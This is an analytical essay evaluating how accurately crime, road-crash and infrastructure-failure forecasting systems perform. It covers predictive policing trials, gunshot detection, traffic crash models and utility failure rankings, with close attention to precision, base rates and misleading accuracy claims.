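*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the ETAS model with working police analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. For each 12-hour shift in the accuracy test, the model and an analyst each produced twenty boxes, each 150 metres by 150 metres.

To keep patrols from affecting the results, the researchers scored boxes that officers had not received. In Kent, officers received no boxes, and the researchers scored the model and the analyst on the same 58 days. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, officers received either the model's or the analyst's boxes each day, chosen at random. The researchers scored the model on the 117 days when officers had the analyst's boxes, and the analyst on the other 117. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task and relied mainly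 on information about known offenders. The Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours and mostly followed recent crimes.

The table shows sensitivity, the share of reported crimes that fell inside the boxes. The 3-day and 7-day maps, which the researchers added afterwards, choose the boxes with the most crimes over the previous three or seven days. Boxes placed at random would contain about the same share of crime as their share of the land.

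| Division | Land inside the boxes | 3-day map | 7-day map | Analyst | ETAS model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 2.9% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as large a share of crime as the analysts did. Although the analysts' work took hours, their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the 7-day map.

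Much of the model's advantage may come from its use of a longer crime history, covering 365 days. In Southwest, an average of 97% of its boxes stayed the same from one day to the next and 62% were still in place 30 days later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. The model was therefore mostly marking long-standing trouble spots. A plain count of crimes over the same 365 days might have found many of them too, but the trial did not include one. However, Mohler and colleagues say that this type of model has beaten standard hot-spot maps in tests on historical data.

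Precision was very low even in this favourable test. Southwest had 20 boxes per shift and two shifts a day for 117 days, a total of 4,680 boxes. Only 46 crimes fell inside them, so about one box in 100 had a crime.

Researchers often divide the sensitivity by the share of land inside the boxes and call the result the *predictive accuracy index*. Bryant and colleagues point out that widening the outer boundary to take in land with little crime raises the index without changing any forecast, and they warn that vendors could exploit this. The model's scores of 85 in Maidstone and 3.5 in Southwest therefore don't mean that it forecast crime 24 times better in Maidstone.

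The other part of the study tested whether patrolling the boxes reduced crime, using a total of 510 days of patrols across three Los Angeles divisions. A random draw again decided whether officers received the model's boxes or the analysts', and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that the boxes came from two sources. Officers patrolled the boxes when they had time, and the researchers compared each day's crime with the minutes of patrol. When officers had the model's boxes, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4%. For the analysts' boxes, the estimated reduction was about half as large and could easily have been due to chance.

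The 7.4% is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would usually provide, because random assignment determined whose boxes officers received but not how long they stayed there. Officers have more free time on quiet days, which may have less crime regardless of patrols. The trial also doesn't establish that patrols worked better in the model's boxes than in the analysts'. The two estimates differ by 0.00051 crimes per minute, less than the standard error of that difference (about 0.00067, calculated from the published figures).

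The people running the trial had a stake in its result. Mohler and colleagues disclose that two of them had co-founded PredPol, a company selling predictive policing services, and that three more sat on its advisory board. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the trial. A randomised evaluation of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

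### A comparison in Reading and Slough

In early 2015, Bryant and colleagues tested three commercial products and the Metropolitan Police's own method on the same forecasting task in two English towns. The task was to choose up to 0.31 square kilometres per town for every eight-hour shift and each of four crime types. The police method simply added up the previous three weeks' crimes for each square on a grid, giving more weight to recent and nearby ones, and ranked the squares by total.

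The boxes covered about 1% of the land and contained 9% to 18% of the crimes in Reading and 4% to 10% in Slough. In Reading, only the best and worst of the four methods differed by a statistically significant amount. The police force's own method was therefore statistically indistinguishable from at least two of the three commercial products there, although the evaluators anonymised the results, so readers can't tell which method was which.

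The type of crime made a bigger difference. In Reading, the products correctly forecast between 0% and 5% of burglaries but between 13% and 54% of thefts from the person, such as pickpocketing. For these thefts, a large proportion of one product's correct forecasts were in the town's main shopping and entertainment district, and just over half were for after 11 p.m. An officer who knows Reading would probably have expected this. The trial was also short, with only 23 robberies in Reading, so a few more or fewer correct forecasts could change some of these percentages considerably.

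### The Plainfield test

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) tested software from PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, on records from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Plainfield suited the test because its police had bought the software but hardly used it. The software issued 23,760 forecasts between 25 February and 18 December 2018. Officers visited the predicted location during the forecast shift only 129 times, which the department said was a coincidence. Excluding those left 23,631 forecasts for which no recorded patrol could have deterred the predicted crime.

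The Markup counted a forecast as correct if a crime of the right type occurred inside the box during a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. It used boxes 600 feet on a side, slightly larger than the real ones, to err in the software's favor. For robbery and aggravated assault, 32 of 5,722 forecasts were correct, or 0.6%. Because some forecasts overlapped, those 32 matched only 20 of the 139 crimes on record. The 10,141 burglary forecasts predicted 8 of 116 burglaries. Across all the types of crime it forecast, the software predicted 34 of 336 reported crimes, or 10%.

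Precision was low partly because the software issued so many boxes, about 80 a day in a city that reported about one relevant crime a day. Even if one box had matched each of the 336 crimes, only 1.4% of the boxes would have been right, though overlapping boxes could raise that figure somewhat.

These numbers also mean that a patrol was very unlikely to witness a robbery or assault. Recorded visits averaged about 20 minutes. If a robbery or assault was equally likely at any point in the shift, an officer making such a visit to a typical box had roughly a 1 in 6,000 chance of being there when one happened, so any benefit would have to come from deterrence.

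Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant about a robbery ten feet from a predicted location. A captain in the department told The Markup that he wasn't familiar with the incident. Software that matches 20 robberies and assaults in ten months will produce a few true stories like this, but they don't show how the other 5,690 forecasts turned out. Geolitica did not respond to The Markup's findings.

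### What random boxes would have scored

The Markup describes the software as slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map. It is possible to estimate what the darts would have scored. A 600-foot square covers 0.0129 square miles, which is 0.215% of a city of about six square miles. Plainfield had 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days, or about 0.22 per shift. For boxes placed at random:

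expected matches = 5,722 boxes × 0.22 crimes per shift × 0.00215 of the city ≈ 2.7

The software had 32 matches, about 12 times as many as expected by chance. Counting each crime only once, it had 20. For burglary, the same calculation gives about 4 expected matches, and the software anticipated 8 burglaries. Luck alone would produce that result about one time in 20.

The robbery forecasts had real skill compared with chance even though 99.4% of them were wrong, because a box chosen at random would have been wrong 99.95% of the time.

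Random boxes are a weak baseline, though, because they are as likely to fall on parks and quiet streets as on the blocks known to every local officer for crime. The fair comparison is with an ordinary hot-spot map drawn from the previous year's crime reports, which The Markup's analysis doesn't include.

Seattle's figures suggest how well such a map might do. If half of all crime happens on 4.5% of the blocks, those blocks have about 11 times the average rate. Boxes scattered at random among similarly busy blocks in Plainfield would have had about 30 matches, nearly the same as the software's 32. This estimate is rough at best, because Plainfield isn't Seattle, the Seattle figure covers all kinds of crime, and a map drawn in advance will miss some of the blocks that turn out to be busy. But it gives reason to doubt that the software added much to what such a map would have shown.

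The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which stopped using the software, wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. The R Street Institute concludes that where place-based forecasting has worked, it is hard to tell what the algorithm adds beyond "a well-drawn pin map". The institute also cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies and found only six that were randomised, tested in the field and accounted for crime moving elsewhere.

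*Risk terrain modelling* scores places by features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so its forecasts may offer a possible reason for the risk, which a pin map doesn't. In Newark, New Jersey, it showed that many aggravated assaults were happening in vacant lots. The Markup reports that community groups used this information to turn city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces, a remedy that a location alone would not have suggested.

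### The Chicago study and its "90% accuracy"

In 2022, news outlets reported that an algorithm could predict crime in Chicago a week ahead with 90% accuracy. They were describing *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias in US cities*, in which Rotaru and colleagues divided the city into tiles about 1,000 feet across and modelled how reported events in some tiles related to later events in others.

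The figure of about 90% was the average area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model ranked tiles and weeks with a crime above those without, not the share of alerts that came true.

When crime is rare, a system can have a high area under the ROC curve even though most of its alerts are wrong. Suppose that one tile in 50 has a crime of the forecast type in a given week (an invented figure). A system with a single threshold, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has an area under the curve of 0.90, but only about 16% of its alerts are right. A map that never changes can also have a high area under the curve, because placing busy districts above quiet ones is enough to get most of the ranking right.

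Rotaru and colleagues used their forecasts to examine the police, and reported that enforcement responded differently to rising crime in richer and poorer neighbourhoods. Directing patrols was not the main purpose of the study.

### Phone data and the Sarasota pilot

More recent work has tried to improve forecasts by adding data on where people go. Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025), in *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, combined crime reports, census data and visits recorded by mobile phones in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia from 2019 to 2023. They trained a neural network, of a type often used to predict the next frame of a video, to forecast which 0.2-square-kilometre cells would have a crime in the next 12 hours.

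In all four cities, the network flagged more than 65% of the cells that had a crime, but fewer than 10% of its alerts were correct. The alerts were still much better than chance, since on average only 0.6% (Los Angeles) to 2.0% (Baltimore) of cells had a crime in a 12-hour period. The researchers discarded samples with little or no crime, and including them would probably have lowered the share of correct alerts.

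Under a looser rule, which counted an alert as right if a crime occurred in any touching cell, precision rose to about 50%. At Baltimore's average crime rate, an alert placed at random would be right under this rule about 17% of the time if crimes were independent, and more often in a busy district.

The phone data helped only a little. Adding them to the crime and census data raised the F1 score by about 2% of its previous value when the network had 14 days of history, and by 3% to 7% when it had two days. For a system with 8% precision, gains of that size come to well under one percentage point. Albors Zumel and colleagues did not compare their network with the self-exciting model or an ordinary hot-spot map, so it is unclear whether it would beat these simpler methods. They warn against using the results to direct patrols, because so many false alarms could lead to unjustified policing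 of some areas.

In a pilot in Sarasota, Florida, the city's police chief and deputy chief use a newer forecasting tool, developed by the University of South Florida (USF), when deciding where to deploy officers. USF reports that the tool "was associated with a nearly 20% reduction in crime". But crime in Sarasota was already falling at about that pace. Hoodline's *Sarasota Crime Plummets Again As Cops Tout ‘Amazing’ 3‑Year Turnaround* (2026) reports the police chief's statement that crime fell 18% in 2025, the third yearly fall in a row. The city might therefore have seen about the same reduction without the tool, and crediting the tool would require a comparison with similar areas that didn't use it.

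### Gunshot detection

Gunshot detectors are easier to judge in one respect, because the event has already happened and it only remains to check whether the sound was a gunshot. ShotSpotter, the best-known system, uses microphones spread across a neighbourhood and calculates where a sound came from by comparing when it reached each one. Its maker, now called SoundThinking, also hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers.

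Chicago's Inspector General reported in 2021 that police responded to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts over 17 months and recorded evidence of a gun-related offence in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. In 2024, New York City's Comptroller found that police had confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts, depending on the month. As ShotSpotter's maker replied, a lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody fired a gun, since people may pick up the casings or leave before officers arrive. The company claims 97% accuracy, but that figure depends on police customers reporting mistakes.

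The true precision is probably between these figures, because the confirmation rate counts every alert without evidence of gunfire as a false alarm, while the company's figure counts every undisputed alert as a gunshot. If 97% of the Chicago alerts were real gunfire, officers found evidence at only about 9% of the real shootings. That seems low, although nobody knows the right number. Testing the system with gunfire and fireworks at known times and places would narrow the range. The confirmation rate is still useful to an officer on the way to an alert, because it shows how often colleagues found evidence at earlier ones.

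### Crimes missing from the record

All of these results except the gunshot company's own figure compare alerts with what the police recorded, and many crimes are never reported to them. The Markup cites a 2019 report by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics in which only 41% of violent-crime victims had reported the offence. If that rate applied to robberies and assaults everywhere in Plainfield, the 32 matches would represent about 78, and precision would rise from 0.6% to 1.4%. Sensitivity and the advantage over random boxes would stay the same, because the unreported crimes would raise both sides of each comparison by the same proportion.

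However, people report crime more often in some places than in others. Suppose two streets each have ten burglaries, and residents report eight on one street and four on the other. Software trained on the reports will rate the first street as twice as risky, and that rating will look correct when checked against the same reports. Police record some offences, such as drug possession, mainly when officers go looking for them, so patrols can affect later forecasts. Albors Zumel and colleagues left drug offences out of their data partly to avoid this.

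Police records can also include events that may not have been crimes. When The Markup accepted a report of any kind as a match, the share of successful Plainfield forecasts rose to 18%. But those reports included a catch-all category that contained alerts from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, so an unconfirmed alert could make a forecast count as correct.

Even when a crime is recorded, the place or time may be wrong. Bryant and colleagues cite a study with West Midlands Police which found that only 31% of robberies had the correct location, with an average error of 193 metres, more than the width of a box in the Los Angeles trial. In Reading and Slough, 55% of burglaries could have happened in more than one shift, as can happen when the occupants are out all day. Such errors can make a correct forecast look like a miss. They also affect hot-spot maps, so the fairest test scores the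 forecast and the map on the same records, using boxes and shifts no finer than those records can support.

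## How well road crashes can be forecast

Software can pick out stretches of road where a crash in the next hour is several times more likely than average. Most of its warnings are still not followed by a crash, because crashes are rare on any given stretch in a single hour. In tests in Missouri and Florida, the best overall result was about one correct warning in six. Some of the much higher reported success rates come from systems that detect crashes after they happen.

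### Three horizons

The term "crash prediction" covers three tasks, which use different data and allow different responses.

| Horizon | Usual inputs | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| An area over a shift or longer | Past crashes, weather, holidays, sports events, usual congestion | Set staffing levels, plan patrol routes, station roadside-assistance trucks |
| A road segment over the next minutes or hours | Live speeds and traffic volumes, hard braking, rain and ice, roadworks, crash history | Lower variable speed limits, control traffic joining from ramps, post warnings on signs, move a patrol nearby |
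| One vehicle over the next few seconds | Cameras or other sensors on the vehicle, predicted paths of other road users | Brake or warn the driver |

### Forecasts for an area and a shift

Tennessee's CRASH tool forecasts crashes for four-hour periods in blocks of 42 square miles, each about six and a half miles across. The state's transportation and safety departments developed it with Vanderbilt University. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Crash Prediction Model for Tennessee Showed Response Time Savings* (2025), the tool combines past crashes with congestion data, readings from 40 weather stations and a calendar of special events.

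In a simulation with 20 roadside-assistance trucks, the model improved average response times by 19%. Simulations with other numbers of trucks gave average improvements of up to 8%. With ten or fewer trucks, each responder travelled up to 4.5 kilometres less per crash, which saved more than four and a half minutes.

The forecast can produce these savings without being right about any particular block, because a truck responds faster if it waits closer, on average, to the next crash. But a simulation can't show whether real dispatchers would follow the plan, or whether the trucks' presence would prevent any crashes.

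The US Department of Transportation also says the model was 70% accurate in identifying areas of concern for crashes and for alcohol and drug incidents. That figure means little unless we know what share of the state the model marked as a concern. If it means that 70% of incidents fell inside the marked areas, marking 70% of the state at random would have done as well.

*Forecasting the Emergence and Evolution of Crash Hotspots* (2026) uses a longer time scale. Its model uses weekly crash maps of six Wisconsin counties to forecast where clusters will form and track how each one develops. An agency could use these forecasts to plan next week's patrols, but not to decide whether to lower a speed limit on a given afternoon.

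### How real-time models estimate risk

Researchers have studied the shorter horizon for more than two decades. Abdel-Aty, Pande and colleagues (2004), in *Linking Crash Patterns to ITS-Related Archived Data*, described real-time models for about 36 miles of Interstate 4 in central Florida. A common method is to collect traffic-sensor readings from the minutes before each known crash and from times without a crash, then fit a model that separates the two groups.

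Crashes are so rare that researchers often rebalance the data before fitting a model, for example by keeping only a few uneventful periods for each crash or by generating artificial crash cases. *Approach-Level Real-Time Crash Risk Analysis for Signalized Intersections* (2018) contrasts this with a model that other researchers fitted to the original, unbalanced data.

Balancing can help a model learn to rank periods by risk, but it makes the probabilities far too high. If the non-crash cases are otherwise representative, the correction is:

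real odds = model's odds × (real odds of a crash ÷ odds of a crash in the training sample)

Suppose half the training cases are crashes, so the odds of a crash in the sample are 1 to 1. The model gives a stretch of road an 80% chance of a crash, which is odds of 4 to 1. If crashes really occur in one period out of 1,000, the corrected odds are 4 to 999, or a chance of about 0.4%. An operator who sees only the uncorrected 80% would greatly overestimate the risk.

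Models can also predict *secondary crashes*, which happen in the disruption after an earlier crash, as on Interstate 70 in 2023. Many of these models need the first crash's type, severity and duration, which operators rarely know in time. *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* (2026) presents a model that doesn't need these details. It uses traffic conditions where the first crash happened and further back, where a queue may be forming. Secondary crashes were more likely when traffic was slow and the density of vehicles was changing sharply.

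Several separate models had areas under the ROC curve between 0.65 and 0.90, and combining them raised the area to 0.95. As with the Chicago crime model, that figure isn't the share of warnings that came true. The combined model now runs in a Florida traffic-management system.

### The Ohio pilot

The model behind Ohio's Road Risk Score estimates crashes per mile per hour on each road segment, for each hour of the next 30 days and each quarter-hour of the next hour. The developers divided the study area into one-mile squares and trained a separate model for each, so the model for a rural square can give more weight to blowing snow if snow contributed to past crashes there.

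The model then converts its estimate of crashes per mile per hour into the relative score, which runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0.95 or above means that a segment is in the riskiest 1% of conditions across all roads and times. The score is not a probability, although the Ohio Department of Transportation calls it one. The original estimate would be more useful to anyone weighing the cost of a response.

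The developers trained the model on crashes from 2020 to November 2022 and tested it on December 2022. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as high risk. At any given hour, about 4% of segment observations were high risk, and these contained about 20% of all crashes, five times their proportional share.

The department also states that a camera or patrol at a high-risk segment is three times as likely to observe a crash as one at a segment that isn't high risk. That doesn't follow from the other two figures:

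(20% of crashes ÷ 4% of observations) ÷ (80% of crashes ÷ 96% of observations) = 5 ÷ 0.83 = 6

With 20% of crashes on high-risk segments, the ratio would be three only if about 8% of observations were high risk. The department says the 4% varied with conditions, which might explain part of the difference, but it doesn't show how it calculated the "3x".

The second test used the model after deployment. In June and July 2025, there were 70 severe crashes on roads with available scores, and about a third of them happened on high-risk segments. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 20%, because the evaluation doesn't give the share of observations that were high risk in those months. If that share was still 4%, high-risk segments had about eight times as many severe crashes as chance would produce, but if it had risen to 20%, they had less than twice as many. The share could well have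 changed, because the developers had added live traffic volumes, hard braking and weather to the scores during the previous year.

The sample is also small. If 23 of the 70 crashes were on high-risk segments, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 22% to 45%. The 2025 test counted only severe crashes, while the 2022 test counted all crashes, so the two results would be hard to compare even with the missing figure.

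Neither test compared the model with a simple alternative, such as a table of past crash rates for each segment and hour. Such a table might have found many of the same places and times, because crash history was the main factor in the original scores and scores tended to be higher during the morning commute and from 5 to 9 p.m. The department says the model has "moderate predictive power" and isn't meant to predict the exact time and place of each crash.

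### The risk on a flagged segment

Ohio's training data contain about 760,000 crashes on 1.3 million road segments over 35 months, or about 25,600 hours. The average chance of a crash on one segment in one hour is therefore about 1 in 44,000. For a high-risk segment with five times the average risk, the chance is about 1 in 8,700.

If the December 2022 shares applied to all 1.3 million segments, about 52,000 would be high risk in any given hour. About six crashes would happen on them during that hour, and about 24 elsewhere.

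This average includes many quiet roads, and the risk on a busy motorway is much higher. The Federal Highway Administration's *ATCMTD I270 Predictive Layered Operations Initiatives*, an evaluation of a pilot in St. Louis, Missouri, reports 63,212 crashes over six years on about 237 miles of interstate. At that rate, a third of a mile has a crash about once every 590 hours. If a flag there also meant five times the average risk, the chance of a crash in the next hour would be about 1 in 120.

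A patrol car sent to a single flagged stretch for an hour would therefore almost certainly see no crash, even on a busy interstate. Stationing the car within reach of many flagged stretches makes more sense, as does a cheap measure that covers all of them, such as a message on roadside signs. Ohio plans to measure the effect of such steps when it extends the system statewide.

### WayCare in Florida

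Florida's test of the commercial system WayCare shows how much a forecast's success can depend on the time of day. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Dynamic Crash Prediction Methodologies to FDOT Safety*, chose WayCare after comparing the available products. The company built a model for a section of Interstate 95 and East Sunrise Boulevard, a busy city road, using data from 2015 to 2019. The model used traffic and crash data from the previous nine hours to forecast crashes in the next three.

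The researchers tested it on records from January, February and July 2020. Nobody acted on the forecasts, so the results measure only prediction.

| Site | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate 95 | 25% | 17% |
| East Sunrise Boulevard | 11% | 7% |

(The researchers' "false alarm rates" of 83% and 93% are false-alarm ratios.)

On Interstate 95, the model predicted about 60% of crashes between 3 and 6 p.m., but none in most of the midday and night tests. The overall results don't rule out that a rule giving an alert every weekday afternoon would have done about as well.

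WayCare's evaluation on the 2015–2019 data found that its model could predict 54% of crashes on Interstate 95 across all periods. The comparable figure in Wang and colleagues' test was 25%, although they describe their afternoon results as close to WayCare's. The pandemic probably explains little of the gap between 54% and 25%, because the model predicted 55% of afternoon crashes in July 2020, compared with 64% in January and February, before traffic collapsed.

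Wang and colleagues suggest that some false alarms preceded near misses or unreported minor crashes. This is possible, but an agency would need video or another independent record to find out how many did. They recommend starting on freeways and working with the company to improve the other hours. They propose responding with warning signs, parked police cars with flashing lights, and advance notice to the state's roadside-assistance patrols.

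### Prediction and detection in St. Louis

The US Department of Transportation's *Machine Learning Tool Accurately Predicted 86 Percent of Incidents* (2025) states that 790 of the St. Louis pilot's 922 "predictions" in July 2023 were correct. The Federal Highway Administration's full evaluation gives a very different result for the part of the system that forecast crashes.

The pilot included three tools. One marked *crash risk areas*, stretches of interstate where it forecast a crash in a given direction of travel over the next few hours. Another collected reports of incidents that had already happened. The third analysed video from roadside cameras and issued alerts for stopped vehicles, congestion, slow traffic, pedestrians and poor visibility.

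The table shows how often a crash in the right direction occurred after the first tool showed operators a crash risk area. The number of successes is calculated from the other two columns.

| Month | Areas displayed | Followed by a crash | Successes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 752 | 4.1% | 31 |
| April 2023 | 766 | 3.4% | 26 |
| July 2023 | 904 | 5.4% | 49 |
| October 2023 | 367 | 10.9% | 40 |

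For 2022, the evaluation contains two sets of percentages that disagree, such as 1.4% and 4.4% for February.

Precision doubled between July and October 2023, after the company displayed fewer areas and shortened the forecast window from three hours to one. A shorter window normally makes success harder, so the improvement may well be real, although it rests on a single month. These warnings were probably also much better than chance. A random mile of the region's interstates, in one direction, has about a 0.25% chance of a crash in an average hour. (Longer areas and busier hours would raise that figure.)

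Missouri's transportation department never acted on the crash risk areas, because it was short of staff and the early forecasts were poor. The low precision therefore can't be explained by crashes having been prevented. The department's incident manager told the evaluators that experienced staff already knew where to wait for crashes. Two other managers wanted warnings only for unusual places or times. The software was poorly suited to that because it looked for clusters of past crashes. For a long period it marked few areas on Interstate 44, where past crashes were more scattered.

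The 86% figure almost certainly describes the video alerts. The US Department of Transportation blames a rise in false positives on camera settings, and the full evaluation found that moving a camera from its usual position caused false video alerts. The number of "predictions" also fits the video tool, which gave about 1,000 alerts a month in 2023. A correct video alert means that the camera showed a stopped car or a traffic jam, not that the software predicted one.

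According to the same federal summary, the system detected 157 of 320 crashes before police radio, the navigation app Waze and all other tools, and another 26 at the same time. Early detection is useful, but all 320 crashes had already happened. The incident manager rated the crash tool 1 out of 5 for prediction and 4 for managing incidents.

Detecting a crash is easier than forecasting one, because a crash usually disturbs traffic in a way that sensors can measure. *Real-Time Lane-Level Crash Detection on Freeways Using Sparse Telematics Data* (2025) reports a system that found 62 of 83 crashes from vehicle-location data, with three false alarms in 491 cases without a crash. Some of its alerts came before the official report time because the system detected those crashes before they were reported, not because it predicted them.

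Its 95% precision also depends on how common crashes were in the test sample, about one case in seven. If each case represented an hour on a third of a mile of St. Louis interstate, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 17%.

### A sensitivity of 0.802 and a false-alarm rate of 0.252

A web-based crash-prediction tool from central Florida has a published sensitivity of 0.802 and a false-alarm rate of 0.252, based on one month of real crashes. The developers allowed some tolerance in place and time when matching alerts to crashes, which makes both numbers look better. The abstract of their evaluation doesn't make clear whether 0.252 is a false-alarm rate or a false-alarm ratio, and the two would lead to very different conclusions.

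If it is a true false-alarm rate, an alert multiplies the odds of a crash by about 3.2 (0.802 ÷ 0.252). At the St. Louis interstate rate of one crash per 590 segment-hours:

precision = (0.802 × 1/590) ÷ [(0.802 × 1/590) + (0.252 × 589/590)] ≈ 0.5%

An operator monitoring 590 such segments would see about 148 false alarms an hour, and the system would catch the one crash in that hour four times out of five.

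If the developers used the term as Wang and colleagues did, 25.2% of alerts were false, for a precision of 74.8%. That would be more than four times WayCare's precision on Interstate 95, though a loose rule for matching alerts to crashes might account for much of the difference. A buyer can settle the question by asking how many alerts the system issued in the test month and how many matched a crash.

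### Warnings seconds before a collision

The base rate is less of an obstacle for forecasts a few seconds ahead, because a system can concentrate on the road users near one vehicle, but false alarms are still frequent. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor for self-driving software. The software predicts where nearby road users will go and plans the car's path. The monitor uses those predictions, the planned path and some of the software's internal data to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds.

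The researchers tested it with four driving programs on recordings of real journeys. They counted a collision episode whenever the path a program planned would have brought the car within one metre of another road user. These collisions were hypothetical, because the car in the recordings didn't follow the planned path.

With the threshold set to allow one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected between 34% and 54% of episodes, depending on the driving program. With one false alarm every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. These figures may overstate how often the monitor gave enough warning to act on, because an alarm counted as a detection if it came at any time from three seconds before an episode to the end of it.

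A driver would not tolerate a false alarm every two minutes for long. Xiong and colleagues couldn't measure performance at a more practical rate, such as one an hour, because the test recordings totalled only about 50 minutes. Better monitoring of the planned path also can't fully make up for the driving software's failures to detect objects. In 11% to 21% of the moments labelled as collisions, the software hadn't detected the object involved.

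Here too, the share of alarms that are right depends on the base rate of danger. With UniAD, one of the driving programs, about 8% of the moments in the road recordings were dangerous, and 63% of alarms were right at the threshold that caught half of those moments. In a simulator where half the moments were dangerous, 95% of alarms were right at the threshold that caught half of them.

The researchers also used the monitor to trigger automatic braking in the simulator, which cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. A simple rule that braked when the predicted paths overlapped cut it to 33.3%. The monitor almost eliminated collisions with stationary objects, but the car still crashed in 55.6% of the head-on scenarios. Every scenario was designed to be dangerous, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would brake unnecessarily in ordinary driving.

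## How well infrastructure failures can be forecast

A water main or power cable often weakens for years before it fails, so forecasters have more evidence than they do for a burglary or a car crash. They can use records of past faults to identify pipes, cables and manholes that are several times more likely than average to fail over the next year or more. Forecasting the day of a failure is much harder and usually requires instruments that track the damage as it grows.

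### Wear, sudden collapse and outside shocks

Gradual wear gives the longest warning. A worn pump bearing usually vibrates more from month to month, and a sensor can track the increase. The insulation on underground power cables also breaks down over months or years, though the utility may have only indirect signs of it, such as reports of flickering lights.

A slope, a dam or an overheated part can seem stable until the load on it exceeds its strength. Its movement or temperature may then rise quickly, giving days, hours or minutes of warning. At East Palestine, a wheel bearing heated up quickly before the train derailed. But when an excavator cuts through a sound gas pipe, sensors on the pipe have nothing to detect beforehand. A forecast would need information about the digging, such as excavation permits.

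Many failures combine slow weakening with a sudden trigger. In the University at Buffalo's *What causes water main breaks?* (2026), the engineer Xudong Fan explains that freezing and thawing deform the soil and put extra stress on pipes, which may be the main reason more break in winter. A corroded main may therefore not break until the next hard frost. Its condition helps forecast whether it will break, but when it breaks depends partly on the weather.

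### Forecasting a year and forecasting a day

The water authority in Suffolk County, New York, has about 500 breaks a year on 6,100 miles of mains, according to WSHU's *Suffolk County Water Authority uses AI to prevent water main breaks* (2026). That averages one break per mile about every 12 years. Suppose software could find miles of pipe that break at ten times the average rate (an invented figure). If breaks were independent, each of those miles would have about a 56% chance of a break within a year, but only a 1 in 450 chance on any given day. Those odds might justify replacing the pipe, but they wouldn't justify sending a crew to wait beside it.

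New York City's power company, Con Edison, worked with Columbia University to forecast fires, explosions and heavy smoke in manholes. According to *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, by Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, the team first tried to forecast about 60 days ahead because the company's experts thought that would be useful. But even if the team knew that a manhole would have a second event within 60 days of the first, it was almost impossible to predict when. The team settled on forecasts for a whole year.

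### Con Edison's manholes and cables

The manhole forecasts relied mainly on trouble tickets, the notes that dispatchers typed when something went wrong. Dispatchers wrote "service box" in at least 38 ways, and the code for the type of trouble often did not match experts' views of how serious an event was. The software sorted the tickets into serious events, possible precursors and irrelevant reports. It then ranked manholes using their event histories, inspection reports and cable records.

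The team tested the ranking on events in the Bronx in 2009, using a database with no data from that year. The riskiest 10% of the list, 2,721 of 27,212 manholes, included 8 of the 18 that had a serious event, or 44%. The riskiest 20% included 10 of them. With so few events, the 95% interval for the 44% runs from about 22% to 69%, but even the low end is about twice the 10% expected from a random list. The test doesn't show how much better the ranking was than a simple count of past tickets.

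Only about one in 340 of the manholes in the top 10% had a serious event that year, so a high rank is a poor reason to close a street but a better reason to inspect one manhole before another. *Reactive point processes* (2015), a later study of Con Edison's manholes, reports that each one gets a targeted inspection every five years. Inspectors would therefore visit about 5,440 Bronx manholes a year, the same number as in the riskiest 20%. They would have reached about four of the 18 trouble spots by visiting manholes in random order and ten by following the list, though they might not have found and fixed the faults.

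The later study ranked about 53,000 manholes for every day of 2010. Its model, which resembles the self-exciting crime model, was competitive with a longer-term model that used counts of past events. This result isn't evidence that the model could predict the day of a fire.

Live measurements seem to have helped more with Con Edison's feeders, the high-voltage cables that carry power from substations into neighbourhoods. Software used recent electrical disturbances, loads and outages to re-rank the feeders by risk of failure every four hours. By 2008, more than 60% of feeder failures occurred on the 15% of feeders ranked most at risk at the time, up from less than 30% in 2005. Fewer than 1% occurred on the quarter ranked safest. Both the highest and lowest risk rankings could help an operator decide which feeder to take out of service for maintenance.

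### Water mains in Syracuse

Many utilities decide which water mains to replace based on age or past breaks. Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk*, compared both rules with machine learning in Syracuse, New York. They trained models on earlier records and forecast which city blocks would have a break in the next three years. The city could afford to replace the mains on about 52 of its 5,263 blocks in that time, so the researchers scored each method on its top 52 blocks.

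| How the 52 blocks were chosen | Share with a break within three years | Blocks (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8% | 4 |
| Oldest pipes | 10% | 5 |
| Most past breaks | 48% | 25 |
| Best machine-learning model | 62% | 32 |

Choosing the oldest pipes was hardly better than choosing at random. In a thesis that used more than 10 million yearly pipe records from four countries, Laven found that break rates peak at about 40 years of age and then decline for several decades. One possible reason is that the weakest pipes have already broken and been removed, leaving sturdier ones.

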